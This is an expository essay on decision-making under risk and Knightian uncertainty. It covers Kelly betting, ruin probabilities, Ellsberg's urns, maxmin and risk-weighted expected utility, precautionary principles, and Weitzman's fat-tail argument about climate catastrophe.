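A gambler who stakes more than half her wealth on each bet is almost certain to end up poorer if she continues long enough, even though every bet is in her favor. For the same reason, a person with logarithmic utility refuses to stake $100 at these odds when she has less than $200. The Kelly criterion amounts to maximizing expected logarithmic utility at each bet.

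Some writers treat the highest long-run growth as the only rational aim. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, objects that this would make every utility function other than the logarithm irrational. The objection is fair, since someone may prefer steadier growth and stake only 10% of their money. The number of bets also matters. Verkes notes that staking everything may be the smarter choice over a few bets, but a gambler who keeps doing so indefinitely will lose it all with probability one.

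How far this undermines the second premise depends on how large the stakes are relative to the person's wealth. The physicist Ole Peters has argued that people who decline certain favorable bets are not irrational, because they understand that the bets are a bad deal. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, replies that a person should accept if the $100 at stake is a small part of her money, and that such toy problems often don't make clear whether it is her last $100. If she has $50,000 and the stake stays at $100, her gains and losses add up almost exactly as the pumps' costs do. A firm that reinvests everything in its next project is much closer to the gambler.

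### Losses that end the series

A person benefits from averaging only if she is still there to make the later decisions. Someone with $100 who takes Samuelson's bet has an even chance of being unable to take it again. Let x be the chance that a person who keeps betting $100 at a time will at some point be $100 down. She gets there by losing the next bet, or by winning $200 and then losing $100 three times over, so

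x = ½ + ½x³

The solution is about 0.62. With $500, she is ruined if she falls by $100 five times, which has a chance of x⁵, or about 9%. With $1,000, the chance of ruin is 0.8%. Samuelson's colleague avoided this problem because he would have been bound to complete all hundred tosses. A company usually has no such arrangement with its creditors, so it needs enough reserves to cover an unlucky run. Even a casino, as Samuelson observed, can reduce but never eliminate the chance that a gambler's luck will bankrupt it.

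Repetition does the opposite of averaging when one event is enough to cause ruin. If the chance is q each year and the years are independent, the chance of ruin within T years is

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

A 0.1% annual risk of ruin becomes 4.9% over 50 years and 9.5% over a century, and after about 700 years ruin is more likely than not. A manager who reviews the risk annually may dismiss it every time, although she would not accept a 4.9% risk if she had to decide once for all 50 years. Judging each choice as part of a policy makes her more careful about this risk, even though it makes her more willing to go without a laptop warranty.

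She can account for much of this using expected cost if she counts the full loss. Suppose a firm could remove the 0.1% risk of ruin for 1 a year. If ruin costs only the plant, worth 500, the expected loss is 0.5 a year and protection isn't worth buying. But a ruined firm also loses its future profits. If these would have been 100 a year for another 50 years, the loss is 5,500 and the expected loss is 5.5 a year, so the firm should pay. The first calculation understated the loss, and the firm can correct that without adopting the worst-case rule.

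### When expected cost is the right guide

A decision-maker can rely on averaging when her losses are mostly independent, no single loss is large compared with her reserves or her other losses combined, and she makes enough decisions for the expected saving to exceed the likely variation. Routine maintenance, stock control and small insurance policies often meet these conditions. When a decision doesn't meet them, expected cost may still be the right guide if the loss is small relative to wealth or enough people share it.

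Whether risks average out also depends on whose decisions are counted. A manager with only one project may lose her job if it fails. Her firm may have a hundred such projects and would do better if she took the risk. If the firm judges her only by results, it gives her a reason to be more cautious than it would like.

Averaging cannot correct a mistaken probability, because the same mistake affects every decision. If each of the 1,000 pumps has a 6% chance of failing instead of the 1% the company assumed, going without backups costs about 12,000 a year, while buying a backup for every pump costs 10,000. Owning more pumps makes the company's loss larger and more certain, although the company would also learn from a year or two of failures that its estimate was wrong. It might never learn this with a single pump, or with a disaster expected once in a thousand years.

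## When the probabilities are unknown

The argument's fourth premise is that probability estimates are least reliable for rare disasters. These estimates can be too high or too low, so the premise supports caution only if the decision-maker has a reason to favor the higher ones.

Expected cost sometimes provides a reason for caution. Suppose the operator cannot tell whether the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and she considers the two figures equally likely. Their average is about 1 in 2,000. With L at 100,000, her expected loss without the backup is about 50, so she pays 10 for it. If she had used a figure halfway between the two in orders of magnitude, about 1 in 32,000, her expected loss would have been about 3 and she would have declined. When an estimate may be off by several factors of ten, a possible underestimate adds much more to the expected loss than a possible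 overestimate takes away. This makes her more cautious without any special rule, but it requires her to say how likely each figure is, which often nobody can do.

### Knowing only a range

Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, and John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction. Keynes thought nobody could calculate a probability for a European war or for the price of copper twenty years ahead.

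*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) distinguishes two forms of Knightian uncertainty. Under *pure* uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes but knows nothing about their probabilities. Under *bounded* uncertainty, she knows that a probability lies within some range, but not where. A range from 1% to 99% is almost pure uncertainty, while a range from 1.99% to 2% is almost ordinary risk. Such uncertainty arises when an event is new, when the parts of a system interact unpredictably, or when too many causes affect the result.

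When the probability is known only to lie within a range, the operator needs a further rule only if that range includes the break-even probability, which is 5% when L is 200. A range of 1% to 20% requires such a rule, but 1% to 3% and 10% to 40% do not. Sunstein makes the same point about a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even though they cannot say where in that range the benefits will fall.

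The *principle of insufficient reason*, an old proposal for the remaining cases, treats all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and in the pump example the chance of failure does depend on how the possibilities are listed. It is one half if they are "works" and "fails", but two thirds if they are "works", "leaks" and "burns out", even though the operator has learned nothing about the pump.

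### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows how people often treat unknown probabilities. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. The chooser knows that urn A has 50 of each color, but she doesn't know the mix in urn B. She picks an urn and a color, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that color. Many people don't mind which color they bet on but prefer urn A to urn B.

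No single set of probabilities fits these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than on black from urn B must think black has less than an even chance in urn B. She must think the same about red, but the two chances must add up to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the choice by supposing that she considers a whole set of probabilities. She works out a bet's expected utility under each of them and judges the bet by the lowest. Economists know this rule as *maxmin expected utility*, and the standard reference is the version that appeared in a journal in 1989. If she thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on black is worth only $40 to her, and so is a bet on red. Either bet on urn A is worth $50. (The dollars stand for utility here.)

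This is Wald's rule applied to expected utilities, and distributionally robust optimization applies it to a set of distributions that the analyst chooses. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which principles of choice lead to it. Ordinary expected utility relies on an *independence axiom*. If someone prefers f to g, or is indifferent between them, that should not change when a coin toss might replace either one with the same third option, h.

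The urns show how this can fail. The chooser is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from urn B, but mixing each bet half and half with the bet on red ends that indifference. The bet on red is unchanged, and she still values it at $40. The bet on black becomes one in which a coin decides which color counts, so it wins exactly half the time whatever the urn holds, and she values it at $50. The mixture is worth more to her because the two bets *hedge* each other, since each does well where the other does badly.

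Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h is constant, meaning it gives the same prospects in every state. A guaranteed $20 provides no hedge, so mixing it in should not change her ranking. They call this weaker axiom *certainty-independence*. They also assume *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They prove that a person whose preferences satisfy these two axioms and a few standard ones chooses as if she were following maxmin expected utility for some set of probabilities.

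The theorem does not determine which set she should use or whether the urn preferences are reasonable. Hedging also provides an argument against those preferences. She can flip a coin to choose the color, which turns a bet on urn B into an even chance and leaves her little reason to pay extra for urn A. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with earlier critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion fail to explain such choices as rational. In Nehring's view, a rational person in this position looks for a robust option and does not try to avoid ambiguity as such. Robust choice depends on the context and may break the usual rules of consistency, as minimax regret does when a rejected offer changes the ranking of two others.

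For the pump, the choice of rule often matters less than one might expect from the theory. Suppose the operator has seen 300 independent trials without a failure. With 95% confidence, the chance of failure is below about 1%. If she takes that as the top of her range, she buys when L exceeds about 1,000. If she instead starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, her estimate after the trials is 1 in 302, and she buys when L exceeds 3,020. The two methods therefore disagree only when L is between about 1,000 and 3,020. If she asks for 99.9% confidence, the top of her range rises to 2.3% and she buys when L exceeds about 440, so the confidence level matters about as much as the rule. Where no trials are possible, she has to base the range on judgment alone.

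### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls defended the worst-case rule for a special purpose in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He did not recommend the rule for choices in general. As Sunstein quotes him, it is plausible when a situation has three features:

1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
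2. She cares very little about what she might gain above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The options that the rule rejects have outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

Rawls thought that these features worked best in combination, and he called the rule "a rule of thumb" for special circumstances.

In 2006 Stephen Gardiner turned the conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. In his basic example, a person chooses between option A, where she either receives $100 or gets shot, and option B, where she either receives $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. If she knows nothing about the probabilities, option B seems clearly right. She gives up at most $50, which she can easily do without, and avoids any chance of being shot.

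The example depends on all three conditions. Sunstein points out that option A might be better if the chance of getting the $100 were 99.99999%. Option A would also be more tempting if it offered $100 million, because the chooser would then care about the gain. If the gun fired only paint, she could accept the bad outcome.

Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic. Otherwise, anyone could block any project by inventing a disaster. But as Sunstein observes, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic requires knowing that its probability is trivial. Savage's requirement that a state not be nearly incredible raises the same difficulty. Gardiner and Savage both use probability to decide which outcomes count, then leave it out when comparing the ones that remain. An outcome just above the threshold therefore counts in full while one just below it is ignored, although the evidence for them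 may be almost the same.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. This example only weakly supports his principle, since risk aversion explains why people buy insurance even when they and the insurer both know the probabilities. His main application is climate change. He argues that the climate is too complex for us to assign reliable probabilities, that the harm could be catastrophic, and that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions.

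Another objection is that no single rule can cover all sensible precautions. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner in *Review Journal of Political Philosophy*, compares precaution to navigation, in which different safeguards suit different stages of a voyage. Gardiner's principle could still be right for the cases that meet its conditions.

### Four circumstances for regulators

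Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, thinks the worst-case rule is usually a bad way to regulate because it is likely to reduce people's well-being, but he describes four circumstances in which it is attractive.

| Circumstance | Would expected cost justify protection anyway? |
|---|---|
| The worst case is very bad and not improbable | Often |
| The worst case is very improbable, but bad enough that the expected loss is still large | Often |
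| The distribution has a *fat tail*, so extreme losses are more common than usual | Often, if the tail can be estimated |
| Nobody can assign probabilities | Cannot be calculated |

Sunstein says the top two may already call for protection under conventional cost-benefit analysis. They correspond to the operator who buys a backup because her expected loss is above 10.

A fat tail also raises the expected loss, so on its own it needs no new rule. But past records may not show the tail. Suppose every loss is at least 1, the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x, and the largest possible loss is 1,000,000. The expected loss is about 14.8. Around 62% of it comes from the amounts by which losses exceed 100, yet a hundred past records would include only about one loss above 100. An analyst who averages the records will usually get a figure that is much too low, which supports the fourth premise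 and also shows the likely direction of the error. Sunstein notes that fat tails and Knightian uncertainty may occur together.

### Why the size of each difference matters

Even when the probabilities are unknown, the worst-case rule can ignore useful information about the outcomes. In an example from Sunstein, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5. Another has a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. The worst-case rule favors the first option, which gives up 5 in the good case to save 1 in the bad case. That is a poor exchange if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, but the rule is much more attractive if it is the difference between life and death.

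If the same event makes both options turn out badly, the safer one has the higher expected value only when the probability of that event is above a break-even point of 5/6, or about 83%. If the worse outcome is actually −1,006, the break-even probability falls to about 0.5%. Someone with little information may be confident that the probability is below 83%, but much less confident that it is below 0.5%.

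Sunstein applies the same reasoning to a new technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. The worst-case rule favors a ban, but a ban has the higher expected value only if the loss is more than 99.5% likely. Sunstein says this kind of balancing is possible without reliable probabilities, though it seems to work best when the decision-maker can at least rule out extreme values.

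With two options, comparing the differences in this way amounts to minimax regret. This rule and the worst-case rule can also support different views of which choice is precautionary. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake that a chemical may save, though the chemical would harm animals that drink from the lake. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as 5. The worst-case rule favors doing nothing, because the loss could reach 17 with treatment but only 12 without it. Minimax regret favors treatment, because the regret is 5 for a needless treatment and 7 for a missed chance to save the lake. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a basis for precaution. The lack of probabilities is therefore not enough to determine which rule a decision-maker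 should follow.

### Trivial or absurd?

Critics object that the worst-case rule can look trivial when Rawls's conditions all hold, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe without needing a principle to justify it. Sunstein accepts that this objection has some force, since real policies rarely cost so little. He also finds it implausible that governments could care very little about what they would lose by following the rule on climate change. A defender can reply that the principle at least helps identify what is in dispute. Gardiner thinks disagreements about climate policy are mostly about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable.

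If the conditions do not all hold, the rule can look absurd. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago that she would have to fly to the next day.

| | The plane crashes | The plane does not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Take the New York job | poor job, alive | poor job, alive |
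| Take the Chicago job | dead | excellent job, alive |

The worst-case rule tells her to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the other job. Harsanyi writes that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He thinks the rule's underlying fault is a lack of continuity, because a rational person's choice should change when the probability of a disaster becomes small enough.

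The example shows that the rule fails as a general guide, but it doesn't count against Rawls's restricted version. Two of the three conditions for that version aren't met, because the traveler has good information about air safety and cares a great deal about the better job.

Harsanyi's stronger reply is that the worst-case rule sometimes gives sensible advice, but only when an option that maximizes expected utility would be about as good. Gardiner's gun example fits this claim. Suppose a person would accept a 1-in-200,000 chance of being shot in return for $50. She can choose option B without the worst-case rule if she believes the chance is higher than that, as someone who knows nothing about the gun easily could. Harsanyi seems right about this example, but his argument works only if she is willing to form a rough belief about the gun.

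One way to defend the rule against his examples is to read the condition about small gains differently. Jonathan Aldred suggests that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary gain can outweigh them. But people accept small risks of death for ordinary gains when they cross the street, so anyone who adopts this reading would have to exclude single deaths from these outcomes or explain why those risks are acceptable.

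Precautionary rules that compare likelihoods have a similar problem. Martin Peterson examined a rule that prefers the option less likely to lead to catastrophe, and treats options as equally good if catastrophe is equally likely under each. Suppose each of two drugs kills one patient in 10,000, but one cures 90% of patients and the other 10%. The rule ranks them equally, which conflicts with the modest requirement that a bad outcome should count for less when it is less likely. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains even if the decision-maker cannot compare every pair of probabilities or values. Defenders of the rule therefore cannot resolve the conflict merely by appealing to deep uncertainty.

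These rules could let ordinary benefits break ties, and Stewart allows that some would. They would still reject the better drug if it killed 1.01 patients in 10,000 and the other drug killed 1. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) proves related results and concludes that such rules are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

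### Infinite risk aversion

Economists often object that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow the worst-case rule. Suppose a person's wealth, W, has an even chance of being 1,000,000 or 100,000. With logarithmic utility, she values this prospect as much as a guaranteed wealth of about 316,000. With U = −1/W², the equivalent guaranteed wealth is about 141,000, and with U = −1/W¹⁰, it is about 107,000. As her risk aversion increases without limit, it approaches 100,000, the worst outcome. The economist Richard Musgrave thought such extreme risk aversion unlikely, because people would accept a somewhat lower guaranteed minimum in return for larger gains.

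Sunstein replies that the objection assumes known probabilities. If a person doesn't know the probabilities, choosing the option with the best worst case does not show how she would treat an even chance. He accepts the objection when uncertainty is bounded and every probability in the range is small. The objection does not apply to maxmin expected utility in that case, because the rule still weights the loss by the highest probability in the range.

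Evidence on how people choose also suggests that their caution has limits. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer on the distribution of goods and services. Most participants preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum to both the highest average alone and the rule that favors the worst-off. The experiments concern fairness more than risk, and they show what people prefer without proving that they are right. Still, a minimum set in advance is much less demanding than a rule that always gives priority to the worst outcome.

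### Can a decision-maker have no probabilities?

Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. Following Savage, he held that economists can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. An operator who declines the backup when L is 200 acts as if the chance of failure were below 5%, even if she says she doesn't know it.

Sunstein answers that this describes her choice but gives her no information about the pump. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about traffic. He credits the philosopher Jon Elster with a similar example. A political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

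The disagreement is partly about what rationality requires. Savage's followers can concede that the operator has no measured frequency and still hold that her choices should be consistent with some probability. That claim depends on a principle much like the independence axiom, and people who prefer urn A reject that principle. Anyone who finds their preference reasonable has little reason to accept Friedman's conclusion. Someone who thinks the preference is mistaken can treat Knightian uncertainty as a shortage of evidence and use a rough estimate.

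According to Sunstein, the most forceful objection to the worst-case rule is that pure uncertainty is rare, which would leave few cases for the rule in its original form. Regulators have plenty of past cases for food safety, workplace accidents and air pollution. For less familiar threats, they can often say at least that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. Sunstein largely agrees with the objection but thinks exceptions arise, such as the early stage of a pandemic or the arrival of a new technology like artificial intelligence. He writes that no simple rule is defensible in the hardest cases, but he considers strong protection reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

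Pure uncertainty is rare, which limits what the fourth premise can justify. In most cases, the premise supports using the upper end of a range of probabilities, and the operator still declines the backup if that upper end is low enough.

### Disliking ignorance and disliking risk

Lara Buchak separates two reasons for giving extra attention to worst cases. One is ambiguity aversion, a tendency to decide pessimistically when the probabilities are unclear. The other she calls *risk-avoidance*, which means giving worse outcomes more weight even when their probabilities are clear. She proposes a rule for the latter, *risk-weighted expected utility*. The decision-maker starts with the worst outcome, which she is certain to reach or exceed, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight:

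value = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ is that of the next worst, and so on, and p₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂. The function r expresses her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², each improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, and the less likely the improvement, the smaller its weight relative to its probability. Thoma used this version for Samuelson's bet.

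Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, works through a trip to the beach. The trip has a utility of 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. The probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%, so the expected utility is 4. With squared weights, the value falls to

2 + 0.8² × 1 + 0.4² × 3 = 3.12

Suppose forecasters disagree. One gives the three outcomes probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, another gives them 30%, 50% and 20%, and any forecast between these two is possible. Under the less favorable forecast, the expected utility is 3.3.

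| | Agreed probabilities | Least favorable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 4 | 3.3 |
| Risk-weighted, with squared weights | 3.12 | 2.61 |

A person may have either attitude, both or neither, and each can be moderate. For example, someone who gives three quarters of the weight to the least favorable forecast and one quarter to the most favorable, which has an expected utility of 4.7, would value the trip at 3.65.

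Risk weights can reverse a decision. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) gives the example of a student choosing between law school and music school. Law school offers a 99% chance of a successful career worth 1, and music school offers a 10% chance of one worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in both. The expected utilities are 0.99 for law school and 1 for music school. When the probabilities of success are squared, the values become 0.9801 and 0.1, and law school stays ahead even if success as a musician is worth 90.

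The same weights have much less effect in the pump case. They make a small chance of failure count as roughly twice as large, so an operator who uses them will pay at most about twice the expected loss for protection. With L at 100,000 and a failure chance of 1 in 100,000, she still won't pay 10 for the backup. To pay that much, she would need weights of about r(p) = p¹⁰, and would then treat an even chance of a gain as if it were about one in a thousand. A function that is steep only near certainty would avoid this, but she would have to explain why her attitude changes there.

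In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak compares ambiguity aversion and risk-avoidance as foundations for precaution. She prefers risk-avoidance because she thinks it better identifies the ethical facts that should matter to people who defend worst-case principles. For example, if scientists established the exact chance of a climate disaster under each policy, an argument from ambiguity aversion would lose its basis. But people who want precaution because a disaster would be so bad for its victims would presumably still want it, and risk-avoidance explains why.

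Buchak's argument about climate policy also depends on a principle for choosing on behalf of others. A decision-maker who does not know someone's attitude to risk should assume that the person is as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. Future people bear much of the danger and cannot be asked, so governments should give heavy weight to bad outcomes. There is no agreed figure for how cautious a reasonable person could be, and Buchak herself thinks reasonable attitudes vary widely. The principle therefore supports more caution than expected utility does, but it does not determine how much more.

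Her approach still takes the drawbacks of precautions into account. In her simple model, drastic climate change is equally bad under every policy, but the choice of policy affects how likely it is and how well people live if it does not happen. Suppose unrestricted industry carries a 10% risk of drastic change, and strict limits on emissions reduce the risk to 5%. Drastic change has a utility of 0, and life without it has a utility of 100 under unrestricted industry and 92 under the limits. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected utility, 90 compared with 87.4. With squared weights, the limits score higher, at about 83 compared with 81. If the limits reduced the utility of life without drastic change to 85, they would score lower, at about 77 compared with 81. The worst-case rule ranks the two policies equally in both cases, because drastic change remains possible under either policy.

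## When caution has its own worst case

Almost any precaution may itself lead to disaster. The worst-case rule may then give no reason to prefer the precaution to doing nothing, just as it gave no reason to prefer the limits on emissions.

### Precautions that cause harm

The philosopher Neil Manson raised this objection to a rule he called the *catastrophe principle*, under which the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to justify precautions. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that the objection parallels a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended Christian belief because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to avoid harm. Likewise, banning a pesticide might prevent an ecological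 collapse, but it might also cause a famine. If possibility is enough, the principle forbids both using the pesticide and banning it.

Sunstein made a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Alan Randall, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that the objection assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that acting is typically about as dangerous as not acting. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and case studies of past regulation suggest that the danger usually comes mainly from one or the other. Randall accepts that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat.

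This reply removes the contradiction, but it also requires a regulator to compare the chance that the ban causes a famine with the chance that the pesticide causes a collapse. The catastrophe principle had seemed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

Catriona McKinnon argues for precautions against climate catastrophe because the possible losses are very unequal. Unnecessary precautions would waste money that people could have put to better use, but if nobody takes precautions and the worst happens, survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. Sunstein doubts that the harm from precaution would be so mild, because doing everything possible against the worst climate scenarios would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. Precaution can therefore lead to deaths as well as financial losses, though this does not make the two outcomes equally bad.

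Researchers have tried to count those lives in the case of Germany's nuclear phase-out. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government shut eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated how power stations would have operated without the closures. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. It put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, although the later journal version gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

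The death toll is a statistical estimate based on how death rates vary with air pollution, and it depends on what Germany would have done if it had not closed the reactors. Defenders of the closures can point out that wind and solar output grew by more than nuclear output fell. Critics answer that the new wind and solar power would have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. Nobody can check their assumption that Germany would still have built as much wind and solar power.

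The benefit of the closures is even harder to measure. If a severe accident would cost €300 billion, the closures lower total expected cost only if they cut the annual risk of an accident by more than 1 percentage point at the low estimate of their cost, or about 2.7 points at the high one. Someone who thinks the risk was much smaller should conclude that the closures did more harm than they prevented.

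Precautions other than closing the plants were also possible. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between giving up a risky activity, making harm less likely, reducing the harm, and preparing to repair it afterward. A government could keep its reactors, improve their cooling systems and plan evacuations. The German case therefore counts against one expensive form of caution, but cheaper forms may still have been worthwhile.

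### Benefits that never arrive

Caution can also prevent good outcomes. Sunstein advises regulators to consider best-case scenarios as well as worst-case ones, because some new technologies "may promise miracles". One of his examples is artificial intelligence, which some people think creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, including human extinction. He writes that eliminating its worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also argues that strict regulation of genetically modified food could deprive people in extreme poverty of a cheap source of nutrition.

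A regulator does not need probabilities to protect such benefits if even the smallest possible benefits exceed the costs. Sunstein describes a harder case in which the costs and the benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion or far more, and the possible costs include human extinction. If nobody can assign probabilities, the regulator cannot decide by comparing the ranges.

Sunstein also suggests that when two options have similar downsides and one has a much better upside, regulators might choose the one with the best possible outcome, a rule known as *maximax*. This does not help in the harder case, because extinction is far worse than the worst outcome of a ban.

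One reply to concerns about lost benefits is that harms should count for more. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that people should heed "the prophecy of doom" more than "the prophecy of bliss", but Turner and Hartzell complain that he did not say how much more. Stephen John argues that a government's duty not to harm its population is stronger than its duty to do good, so a decision that causes harm is worse than one that forgoes a benefit.

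Suppose a new vaccine would save 10,000 lives a year but might have a hidden side effect that would kill a million people. Two more years of testing would reveal the side effect, but 20,000 people would die during the delay. To minimize expected deaths, regulators should test if the chance of the side effect is above 2%. If they count a death the vaccine causes as twice as bad as one it fails to prevent, they should test above 1%. The worst-case rule requires testing however small the chance is. John's view therefore supports some extra caution, but a regulator needs a much stronger principle to ignore the 20,000 deaths.

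Whether the precaution is temporary also matters. Testing delays the vaccine by two years, while a permanent ban would lead to 10,000 deaths every year and, after a century, as many deaths as the side effect would cause. Sunstein says "so be it" to the possibility of taking too many precautions. That attitude is easier to defend when a precaution delays a benefit than when it permanently prevents one.

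### Many hazards and one budget

A society that considers each danger separately may also spend too much on protection overall. Sunstein imagines one that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and as many lesser but still serious hazards with probabilities from 1% to 90%. Removing any of these dangers is expensive. If the society follows the worst-case rule, it may spend everything on one or two of the catastrophes and have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

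People who use expected utility can face the same problem. *Averting catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) found that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost of doing so. It concludes that cost-benefit analysis can fail when applied to catastrophes one at a time.

For example, suppose a society consumes 100 a year and faces ten independent hazards. Each has a 10% chance of halving consumption, and society can remove any of them for 6. With logarithmic utility, removing one hazard is worth about 6.7% of consumption. An analyst who looks at each hazard separately will therefore recommend paying 6 to remove each of the ten.

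| Hazards removed | Consumption left after paying | Equivalent certain consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 94 | 50.4 |
| 2 | 88 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 70 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 40.0 |

The last column gives the guaranteed level of consumption that people would value as much as what they have after paying, with the remaining hazards still in place. The best plan is to remove two hazards. Removing a third would cost another 6, which is 6.8% of the remaining 88 and slightly more than the protection is worth. Removing all ten leaves people worse off than removing none.

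The worst-case rule nevertheless favors removing all ten. That guarantees 40, while leaving even one hazard in place could reduce consumption to 23.

The mistake matters only when the measures use a large share of society's resources. If each cost 0.6, removing all ten hazards would leave 94, which is consistent with the separate recommendations. Society can also look for measures that work against several hazards at once. A laboratory network that detects new diseases, for example, might help against both natural and engineered epidemics. In the example with ten hazards, a measure that removed five of them for 12 would raise the equivalent certain consumption to about 62. But when separate protection is expensive, a cautious society still has to choose which catastrophes to guard against.

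### When a tiny probability dominates the average

Minimizing expected cost can lead to the same kind of excess as the worst-case rule, even though it gives less weight to less likely disasters. Weitzman (2009) showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Under the assumptions of his *dismal theorem*, the least likely disasters add so much to the expected value of saving a little more for the future that it becomes infinite.

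Extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. Suppose future consumption is eʸ times what it is today, so that a large negative y means a disaster. With a common family of utility functions, an extra unit is then worth e^(−ηy) times as much as it is today, where η measures risk aversion and is 1 for logarithmic utility. Its expected value is

E = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of y. As y becomes more negative, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. The total stays finite only if f(y) falls fast enough to offset that growth. Weitzman calls a tail *fat* if its probability falls more slowly than exponentially.

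The table compares a thin tail with a fat one, using logarithmic utility. The contributions are probability times value.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Thin-tail probability | Contribution | Fat-tail probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 1 in 400 | 0.25 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | almost 0 | 1 in 900 | 1.1 |
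| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ | almost 0 | 1 in 1,600 | 6.25 |

The first row accounts for almost all of the total when the tail is thin, but when the tail is fat, the contributions eventually grow from each row to the next, so the total has no limit.

The other part of Weitzman's argument explains why the tail should be fat. Suppose y follows a bell curve, which has a thin tail, but an economist has to estimate its spread from past data. The true spread may be much larger than the estimate. Under standard assumptions, averaging over the possible spreads gives Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. More data make the extremes less likely, but no finite amount makes the tail thin, because records of ordinary years contain too little information about events far outside them.

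Taken literally, the result means that people should give up almost everything now to leave a little more for the future. Weitzman avoids this conclusion by limiting how much society would pay to prevent the end of civilization or of the natural world. The limit resembles the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. But the answer depends heavily on the limit. In the fat-tailed example, the disasters contribute about 4.3 in total if the value of an extra unit cannot exceed 1,000, and about 30 if the limit is 10,000. With the thin tail, the total is about 0.1 with either limit.

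Weitzman's main example is the warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. He used 22 studies to estimate a chance of about 5% that it would exceed 7°C and about 1% that it would exceed 10°C. Warming may also release greenhouse gases from soils and permafrost. His formula for warming is 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. Warming of 10°C corresponds to g = 0.88, and adding 0.067 to g for these releases raises the warming to 22.6°C. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

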